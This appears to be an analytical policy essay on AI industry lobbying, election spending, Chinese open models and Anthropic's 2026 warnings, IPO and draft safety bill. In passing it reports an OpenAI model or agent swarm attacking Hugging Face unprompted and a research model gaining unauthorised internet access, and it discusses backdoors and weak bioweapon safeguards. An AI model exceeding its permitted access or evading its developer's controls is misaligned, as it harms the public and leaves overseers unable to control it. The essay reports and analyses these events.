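In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI listed security conditions that the government could set for data centers in friendly countries, including a ban on Chinese equipment and models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". It did not say whether it meant all Chinese models or only those that do these things. Reporters widely understood the submission as a broader call to ban DeepSeek. SiliconANGLE (2025), for example, wrote that OpenAI had asked the government to consider banning the models of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies.

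Even the narrow version would have helped OpenAI, because foreign businesses would run a free Chinese model in allied countries' data centers instead of paying for an American one. OpenAI supported the request with several security claims, and the evidence for them varies widely.

The best-supported claim is that R1 was more willing than its competitors to help with crime. OpenAI linked to testing by the network equipment company Cisco, and Anthropic separately found that R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner was obviously malicious. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but anyone can download R1 and run similar tests. Anthropic also acknowledged that R1 did not have abilities that directly threatened national security, so the finding concerned weak safeguards more than dangerous knowledge. OpenAI gave no evidence for its further suggestion that R1's behavior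 reflected the Communist Party's attitude to American intellectual property.

The privacy claim is half right. Chinese law can require DeepSeek to hand over what people type into its own app, but it cannot give DeepSeek access to a copy of the model running on somebody else's computers. OpenAI had relied on the same fact in its 2024 warning to the NTIA about hackers. A developer cannot see what a hacker does with a separately run copy of its model, and for the same reason it cannot see the data an honest company puts into one.

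OpenAI also wrote that the Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. This is possible and hard to rule out by inspecting a model's weights, but OpenAI gave no example. It sensibly asked the government to test foreign models for hidden back doors. It cited no source for its statement that the Chinese state controls DeepSeek.

American developers have also accused Chinese ones of copying their models by training on the models' answers, a technique called distillation. PC Gamer's *If you don't let us scrape copyrighted content we will lose out* notes that DeepSeek came under suspicion almost immediately. Companies commonly distill their own models. Meta returned to open release in August 2026 with its Glimmer models, which it made by distilling its larger closed model, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

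These accusations are hard for outsiders to check, because the accusing company usually holds the best evidence, its records of who asked what. They also concern lost business more than public danger. If Chinese developers did copy American models, that would weaken the claim that they can catch up unaided, which is a reason to protect the models better rather than to fear the copies. OpenAI's position is awkward because it argues that training on other people's work without permission is fair use. It could reply that a copied model competes directly with the original, and that its customers agree to terms of service. Authors whose books were used in training make a similar complaint about competition.

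### Why developers use Chinese models

Price is one reason to use Chinese open-weight models. Open-weight models are typically cheaper and easier to customize than the leading closed ones, and Chinese start-ups lead in making them, according to an August 2026 WDEZ news report. Models from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek rivaled the top American systems.

Estimates of how widely Chinese models are used depend on who is counted. Andreessen Horowitz's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* says that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and that Chinese open models accounted for up to 30% of AI use in some weeks of 2025. The first figure leaves out everyone who uses only closed models. The second comes from a study with OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and its customers are probably more willing than most to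 try a cheap alternative. Andreessen Horowitz invests in open models, so it also gains if legislators decide that America needs more of them.

A ban limited to sensitive uses is easier to defend than a general one. A hidden back door would matter most in a power grid or a weapons program, so a government might reasonably keep models it cannot fully inspect out of such places, even without proof that any of them has a back door. This reasoning is much weaker for a company that uses a model on its own servers to sort customer messages.

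A general ban could also make some users less secure. In 2026 a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because restrictions on cybersecurity work kept it from using closed ones, according to WDEZ.

Companies disagree about the remedy much as they did in 2025. An August 2026 letter on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026) argues that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem rather than a single leading model. Microsoft rents out computing power, so it can earn money whichever model a customer runs. Zuckerberg wrote in an essay the same month that American developers were at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, including in training data, and that policy should reduce the barriers. Meta had asked for something similar in March 2025, when it was also publishing open models.

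### Giving up regulation for the race

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that dropping safety rules would help a country win the AI race only if the rules slowed companies down, the time saved led to a lasting lead, and that lead made the country safer than the rules would have. He does not dispute that countries compete over AI.

Abiri finds little support for any of this. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a lead of a few months soon disappears. Research on regulation, mostly environmental regulation, generally finds small effects on competitiveness, and clear rules can encourage investment. Without oversight, he argues, AI help with cyberattacks and biological weapons would become available to everyone, including America's adversaries, and developers racing to build systems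 more capable than people would be less likely to keep control of them.

Abiri also notes that in 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, which he sees as China's version of the same sacrifice. But Beijing kept security assessments, compulsory filings about algorithms and strict rules on content. American companies are therefore not racing against unregulated competitors, even if the Chinese rules aim partly at censorship.

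Abiri's evidence about the companies is uneven. He is right that OpenAI and Google used the race to ask for relief from state laws, but he also quotes Anthropic as urging the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". In Anthropic's submission, the sentence continues with "at the federal agencies" and concerns the government's own use of AI, not the rules for developers. His environmental comparison is also imperfect, because a car maker that meets an emissions standard does not usually lose its customers to a free foreign car.

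The best reply to Abiri starts from that difference. If Chinese developers are only months behind and give their models away, a costly American rule may push users towards models it cannot reach. The danger would remain, with American regulators having less influence over it. OpenAI made part of this argument, writing that states can enforce their laws more easily on domestic companies. The lower price of Chinese open models also gives American businesses a reason to switch. But even a short lead might matter a great deal if it came at the right moment. Anthropic wrote that AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It also wrote that chip controls would help the United States keep a durable lead, and a factory for advanced chips is much harder to copy than software.

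The strength of this reply depends on what a particular rule costs. A requirement to license every book in a training set might noticeably raise the price of a model. SB 53's requirements to publish a safety plan and report incidents would not, and it is hard to imagine a business changing suppliers because of them. Neither OpenAI nor Google estimated how much time they would lose to state laws. Anthropic's point about chips is also an argument for regulation, because export controls restrict what American companies may sell, and in November 2026 they disrupted billions of dollars of business.

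## Lobbying records and election money, 2023 to 2026

In March 2025, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. A written request costs almost nothing to send, but lobbying and election records show which causes companies and their executives also spent money on.

### How to read a lobbying disclosure

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that employs lobbyists registers with Congress and reports every quarter. A lobbying firm registers separately for each client. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they contact officials more than once and spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying. A chief executive can therefore meet the president several times a year without appearing in a filing.

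Lobbying registrations contain little detail. Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) describes the subject of the company's lobbying only as "Artificial intelligence policy". It names one lobbyist and lists her former government jobs, as the law requires.

The quarterly reports contain more. The table goes through OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last three months of 2025.

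| Lines | What the form asks | What OpenAI entered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Who is lobbying, and for whom | OpenAI, on its own behalf |
| 8–11 | The quarter, and whether the report corrects or ends an earlier filing | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
| 12–14 | Income for lobbying firms, or expenses for organizations with their own lobbyists | $890,000 in expenses |
| 15 | General areas, from a fixed list of codes | Computer industry; copyright; science and technology |
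| 16 | Specific issues, in the filer's own words | Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright, privacy |
| 17 | Offices contacted | House and Senate on everything; the White House on two areas; the Commerce and Labor departments on science and technology |
| 18 | Lobbyists' names and any former official posts | Four people, two of whom also worked on copyright |
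| 19 | Interests of foreign entities | None named |
| 20–29 | Changes of address, lobbyists or affiliates, and lobbyists' criminal convictions | Nothing |

The report has no line for the company's position on an issue. OpenAI named no bills, and the $890,000 covers all its subjects together, so the report doesn't show how much it spent on copyright or on cybersecurity. OpenAI's March 2025 submission gives its position on copyright. The report doesn't show what the company wanted on state AI laws. President Trump signed an order against those laws during the same quarter, and OpenAI's lobbyists contacted the White House about "artificial intelligence", but that phrase is too broad to show whether they discussed the laws.

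Some companies give more detail in their filings. Anthropic (2026) reported $1.56 million in lobbying spending for the first quarter of 2026 and listed 16 subjects, including the AI OVERWATCH Act on export controls and the KIDS Act on children's online safety. It did not state its position on either bill. A reader of its 2025 submission could guess that it wanted tight chip controls, but nothing in the filing suggests what it wanted from the KIDS Act.

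### What the companies spent

The large companies were lobbying long before ChatGPT, but the AI developers started late. OpenAI reported $260,000 in lobbying spending for the last quarter of 2023, according to Ithildin, an unofficial compilation. Anthropic registered in March 2024. Andreessen Horowitz spent $950,000 in 2023, $1.8 million in 2024 and $1.49 million in the first part of 2025, according to The American Bazaar (2025), citing TechCrunch.

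The next table covers the other companies. The annual figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), Ithildin, and Legilist, a site that lists companies' filings. The 2026 figures come mainly from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, and, for the first quarter, from *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026) by Tech Oversight Project.

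| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Less than in 2025 | $26.29M | $7.1M | $5.99M |
| Alphabet (Google) | Less than in 2025 | $13.10M | $4.1M | $5.3M |
| Microsoft | Slightly more than in 2025 | $9.36M | $2.6M | $3.0M |
| Nvidia | $0.64M | $4.9M | $1.3M | $1.25M |
| Anthropic | $0.72M | $3.13M | $1.56M | $1.97M |
| OpenAI | $1.76M | $2.99M | $1.0M | $1.2M |

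Meta spent more on lobbying than any other company in 2025. It led the large technology companies again in the third quarter of 2026, with $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Anthropic has outspent OpenAI since 2025, though it is the smaller and younger company.

Different compilers get different totals from the same filings. For April to June 2026, Issue One reports $5.3 million for Alphabet, while Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports $3.57 million for Google. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group POGO, puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up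 to $4.42 million.

One likely reason is double counting. A company's own total should already include what it pays outside firms, but those firms also report the money as income. Ithildin adds the two and gets $6.95 million for OpenAI from 2023 to 2025, 39% more than the $5.01 million in OpenAI's own reports. POGO's implied figure exceeds Issue One's by a similar 38%. This may be a coincidence, but adding POGO's number to the table would exaggerate the latest increase.

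### Who does the lobbying

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in 2023, a figure Wei and colleagues cite. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, put the corporate share at 82% for 2025. They searched House records for mentions of AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles and found 3,570 lobbyists, up from 1,332 in 2022. The 3,570 were about a quarter of all lobbyists registered in Washington.

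The 82% figure counts each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. It also gives a lobbyist who mentioned AI once, for a hospital chain, the same weight as one who works only on AI. The tax software company Intuit ranks fourth, with 51 lobbyists, ahead of Amazon. The figures are good evidence that legislators hear mostly from business, but poor evidence of which risks they hear about, because an insurer, a film studio and Nvidia want different things. Tanglis and O'Grady also say the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, which a count of lobbyists cannot establish.

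### Subjects lobbied on and dangers named in public

The table compares the lobbying subjects of early 2026, drawn from Anthropic's filing and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), with the dangers the same companies stressed in their letters and submissions in 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Dangers stressed in public | Subjects lobbied on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; Chinese AI | Copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure |
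| Anthropic | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI acting destructively on its own; Chinese AI | Export controls, copying of models, defense procurement, energy, children's safety, health care, jobs |
| Meta | Chinese models becoming the world's standard | Privacy, encryption, data flows, children's online safety, copyright, chips |
| Google | Global competition | Children's online safety, copyright, chips, workforce training |
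| Nvidia | Chinese chipmakers taking over the market | Export controls |

Neither OpenAI's report nor Anthropic's mentions extinction, loss of control or biological weapons. The companies may still have raised these dangers while lobbying. The forms are organized around bills and agencies, so a lobbyist who discussed bioweapons could truthfully write "national security". Anthropic also listed AI "legislation, regulations and standards", and Axios reports that AI safety standards were among its main lobbying subjects in the following quarter.

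The China argument leads most directly to lobbying because export controls are an existing policy that officials can change. Nvidia's lobbying budget grew more than sevenfold in 2025, the year the US government stopped the company's H20 chip sales to China and then allowed them again.

Children's safety is the clearest mismatch in the other direction, because Meta and Google lobbied on it but left it out of what they told the White House about the AI race in March 2025. Issue One says Meta worked behind the scenes to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given companies immunity from child safety and privacy claims. Meta's lobbying disclosure would not show that effort.

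According to Gold's headline, AI laboratories lobbied on antitrust in the third quarter of 2026. They may have been asking for permission to coordinate on safety, which competition law can make risky, or complaining about larger rivals.

### The fight over state laws

AI companies have spent most openly on preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state ones. In May 2025 Republicans tried to use a budget bill to ban states for ten years from regulating AI. They dropped the ban after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support. She said Congress should not block state laws that protect people until it had passed its own rules on children's safety and privacy (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, 2025).

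That November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans were considering attaching a similar measure to the annual defense bill, and Senator Brian Schatz promised that Democrats would block it. Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive order that would have the Justice Department sue states over their AI laws. On 11 December, Trump signed an order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order could direct federal agencies but could not repeal state laws, so companies that wanted preemption still needed Congress or the courts.

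*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* names Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as opponents of state-level regulation, arguing that a patchwork of laws makes compliance difficult. Minkin (2025) writes in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* that large technology companies heavily backed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and that eight of them spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025. Most of that money probably went to lobbying on other subjects. By April 2026, OpenAI was still pushing for federal preemption of state AI laws, which had failed twice in Congress, while Anthropic focused on safety and tighter regulation (TechCentral.ie, *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic*, 2026).

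The argument against a patchwork of state AI laws supports replacing them with a federal law. The 2025 ban would have removed the state laws, including any like California's SB 53, when Congress had no general AI law to replace them. A company that said it preferred federal rules but backed the ban was asking for up to ten years with no such rules at either level. Its support for the ban is better evidence of what it wanted than its stated preference for a national standard.

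### Two networks of super PACs

Two networks of super PACs made AI regulation an election issue in 2026. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

The super PAC network Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. These are personal gifts, and employees' donations may not reflect a company's views, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. That distinction hardly matters for Andreessen Horowitz, because the donors founded the firm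 and its published requests match the network's aims. It matters more for OpenAI, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started some months later to counter Leading the Future. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit in the network, and another $20 million in late July 2026 (Earle, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, 2026). This money came from the company, so it is easier to attribute to Anthropic than Brockman's money is to OpenAI. In April, Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, a conventional PAC that employees fund with up to $5,000 each a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

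Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic barred the non-profit Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections. Earle reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting a congressional candidate. Both reports can be true if the $3 million came from other donors, or if the condition applied only to the July gift, which came after the primary. Either way, the condition has limited effect, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees the rest of its budget for campaigns.

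Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### The Bores primary

By Sledge's count, the networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York State Assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, together slightly more than Sledge's $21.3 million. Earle puts spending by groups with ties to Anthropic at only $10 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member.

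On any of these figures, more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against regulation. The spending in this race contradicts a claim by Brendan Steinhauser, head of the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", although most of the lobbying money may be.

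Campaign committees must report whether their spending supports or opposes a candidate, while lobbyists do not have to report their position on a bill. But committees report only how much they spend, not what their advertisements say, so the $21.3 million does not show that voters heard about bioweapons, extinction or even AI. An AI network can attack a candidate over anything that might lose him votes, and its donors benefit if he loses. Earle describes a roughly $100,000 advertisement in which Public First Action praised Representative Nikki Budzinski. She had written in a candidate survey that government oversight was essential to address AI's harms, which explains why the group chose her but not what the advertisement said.

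Voters and candidates raised dangers that affected them more directly. In South Carolina, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the election. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centers and automation.

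AI committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. After the New York primary, Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

### Priorities and beliefs

Spending is better evidence of priorities than a letter, because money spent on one fight can't be spent on another. Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action was almost 13 times its federal lobbying budget for 2025, so influencing the debate over regulation clearly mattered to it. Leading the Future spent heavily against a co-author of a state AI law and then mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. That looks more like an attempt to deter legislators and make friends in Congress than to change voters' minds about AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) similarly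 describes the network's purpose as blocking state rules and punishing lawmakers who push them.

Lobbying priorities also follow events. Anthropic's lobbying reached a record in the quarter when the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company's most advanced models offline. Anthropic would have had to lobby that spring regardless of its views on extinction risk.

The sums are also too small to prove conviction. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), and $40 million is 0.004% of that. A company might spend as much on a mild preference, or on a law that could earn the money back many times over. In Earle's article, James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, accused supporters of regulation of seeking such a gain: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors".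 The same suspicion applies to Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm's AI companies would have fewer rules to follow.

Both sides could still be sincere. Someone might have wanted Bores in Congress out of fear that AI could kill millions of people, or to impose expensive rules on smaller rivals. Someone might have opposed him out of a belief that state laws would give China the lead, or only to protect the value of their start-ups.

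## The warnings of 2026 and the stock market listings

In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies warned about losing control of AI more urgently than before, while Anthropic was preparing the largest stock market listing in history. Critics suspected the warnings were a sales pitch. That autumn Anthropic had a draft bill in front of legislators and a prospectus in front of investors, so outsiders can compare what it told each group about the same dangers.

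### From Mythos to the listing

Anthropic at first offered its Mythos model only to selected organizations, through a program called Glasswing. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent the Securities and Exchange Commission a draft of the registration statement required to sell shares to the public. The next day it opened Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in fields like power, water and health care, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Anthropic predicted that many other companies might have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without similar safeguards. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1.

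On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for slowing automated AI development. Early in September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in a post on X and called for a pause. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quotes his warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10%.

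On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to target. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that every leading company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting outside evaluators.

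Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that their three companies and Anthropic endorsed a possible pause that weekend and that global markets fell the following Monday. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26 and listed its shares on November 19 at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and a private placement raised another $26 billion, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*. The shares opened at $111.50 but had fallen to a close of $81.91 by November 24, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*.

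*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, names five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Such a law has better prospects than before because Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

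SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June at $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). OpenAI had lawyers preparing an offering in September but was still private when Anthropic listed.

### What the critics suspect

In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an article carried by ABC News, the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke asked what the companies had to gain. Her answers and those of other critics amount to three separate suspicions.

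One argument is that danger works as advertising, since a model powerful enough to threaten humanity must also be good enough for office work. Burke's best evidence for this is the timing. She reports that the companies used Coxon's post to highlight their safety efforts and present themselves as cautious market leaders, just when they needed fresh capital. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion at the time.

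Share prices give mixed evidence. Investors sold in September, when the leading companies endorsed a pause. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning of Amodei's November essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. An industry-wide pause would cut sales, while the steps Anthropic announced that day would barely reduce them. One morning's trading is also weak evidence.

Amodei's own account supports a narrower version of the suspicion, that a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire and sell. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that the practices sometimes attract customers too. This reputation advertises the company's care more than the product's danger, and the public gains if competitors copy the practices, as Amodei hopes.

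Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, suspects that talk of existential risk is a distraction. She told Burke that it pushes aside present dangers such as military AI systems, which already kill people. Burke adds surveillance, the environmental effects of data centers and hacking incidents to the subjects that companies would rather avoid. Hacking is a weak example, because Amodei based the argument of his September essay on a hacking incident and admitted to less severe ones at Anthropic. Military AI is a stronger one, because Amodei leaves it out of the dangers he lists at the start of that essay, which are loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. If the companies meant to distract voters, they failed on data centers, which voters overwhelmingly rejected in November's ballot measures.

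The third suspicion is that the companies want barriers to entry. The venture capitalists David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, and Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown negotiated by the leading laboratories could lock in their lead. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the companies to slow down and ask for nothing in return. He prefers product liability to government approvals as a check on AI, a position close to the liability clause that Anthropic proposed for SB 1047.

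Sacks reportedly has many AI investments, so his skepticism is no more disinterested than Amodei's alarm. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). The investor Gavin Baker told his followers on X that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would also be good for Amodei's business.

### Which rivals each rule would burden

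Testing the suspicion about barriers requires naming the companies each rule would hold back. The table lists those companies, as inferred from their market positions.

| Proposed rule | Who would carry most of the burden | Anthropic's own position |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside each company | OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which would have to give outsiders access much like an employee's | Already works with such evaluators |
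| Risk assessments, tests and audits | Start-ups and open-weight developers, if the threshold is low enough to include them | Already assesses its own models |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Every company that uses its best models for research, including Anthropic | Waits 14 days voluntarily |
| Limits on the pace of improvement | Companies trying to catch up, such as SpaceX and Meta | Ahead of most competitors |
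| Continued chip export controls | Chinese developers and Nvidia | Buys chips and sells none |

The most disputed detail of a bill that Anthropic drafted is its threshold, which treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. Sacks wrote in October that this would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he added that the cutoff was about 100 times below the level of the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

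Sacks has a point. The European Union uses the same 10²⁵ threshold, but California's is ten times higher, and Meta's Llama 3.1 had already crossed 10²⁵ in 2024. That year Anthropic asked California legislators to let officials raise SB 1047's threshold but never lower it, so its own draft went the other way by setting a low threshold. The low threshold also fits poorly with Amodei's essays, in which, as a commentary in Lawfare observes, he repeatedly asks legislators to spare small companies that are not working at the frontier. There is a safety argument for a low threshold, because developers keep getting more capable models from the same computing power.

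Amodei suggested METR as an outside evaluator, a research organization that tests AI models and had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Olson reports that skeptics point to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. A competitor could sincerely want outside evaluators and still refuse to show METR its training methods.

A shared limit on the pace of AI development would tend to preserve the companies' ranking. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, though it cautioned that the lead might not last. Altman and Musk were therefore endorsing a slowdown that could leave them behind Anthropic. This is evidence against a plot by Anthropic alone, but it is consistent with a group trying to keep everyone else out, with fear, or with knowing that they gave up nothing by endorsing a slowdown.

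Chinese developers might lose the most. Olson expects China to stay out of a voluntary slowdown, which could lead Washington to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Sellers of closed American models would gain from that. Many American businesses that use the cheaper Chinese models would object. These restrictions are Olson's forecast, not one of Amodei's three steps.

### The bill Anthropic drafted

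On October 16 Politico published the draft bill, which Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

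Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the blocking power would be hard to use. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's opinion or the evaluators' and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer. The bill would also override state laws on frontier models, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim judges it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, but praises its sections on security and on AI that automates research.

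In his essay, Amodei had told the public that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within a year, but his company's bill would have made the government win a court case before stopping the model behind it. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft only translated a policy framework from June into legal language, and that the ideas about pacing were too new to include. That framework goes back to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared political institutions to a talking tree that needs a whole day to say hello. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise it.

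Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that nobody puts a complete wish list into a draft. He objects that Anthropic was still offering these terms in September and so must have found them tolerable. He also thinks Anthropic fears the government enforcing rules against it more than it fears the government being unable to enforce rules on everyone. Its fear of enforcement was understandable after the June order.

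Sacks thought the bill covered too many companies, and safety advocates thought it restrained them too little. If both are right, small developers would pay for audits while the largest kept almost complete freedom, as the theory of raising rivals' costs would predict. But the two criticisms partly conflict. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to sell the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If he is right, the audits would be too cheap to keep many start-ups out.

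Amodei's November plan was stricter and would let the government block risky training. By then Anthropic had faced six weeks of criticism from its usual allies and had finished selling its shares, either of which could explain the change.

### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander rejects all three suspicions in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

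For the experts, he relies on a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at large conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Seventy-two percent wanted the field to prioritize safety research more.

The survey figures Alexander quotes are good evidence that the companies did not invent the worry. They do not quite show that outsiders are "just as" concerned, because they do not compare outsiders with company staff. Academics are also less independent than they look, since many take money from large technology companies, as Abdalla and Abdalla found. Most importantly, the respondents were estimating a danger, not endorsing the pacing plan, which Amodei wrote two years later.

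Alexander also lists people who gave up money or jobs to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Their sincerity is hard to doubt, but the list cannot show how common their view is, because employees who leave unworried have no reason to say so publicly.

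Alexander's evidence about Amodei is stronger. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he debated at length with other people interested in AI safety about how to reduce the danger. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing laboratories could cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise money and win.

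Amodei therefore did not invent his fear to sell shares, and he wanted laboratories to coordinate years before he had a company to protect. But his early belief does not show that his present remedy is disinterested. Its threshold, court procedure and override of state laws all date from long after 2017, and someone who has feared AI for 13 years can still prefer the version of a rule that burdens his own company least.

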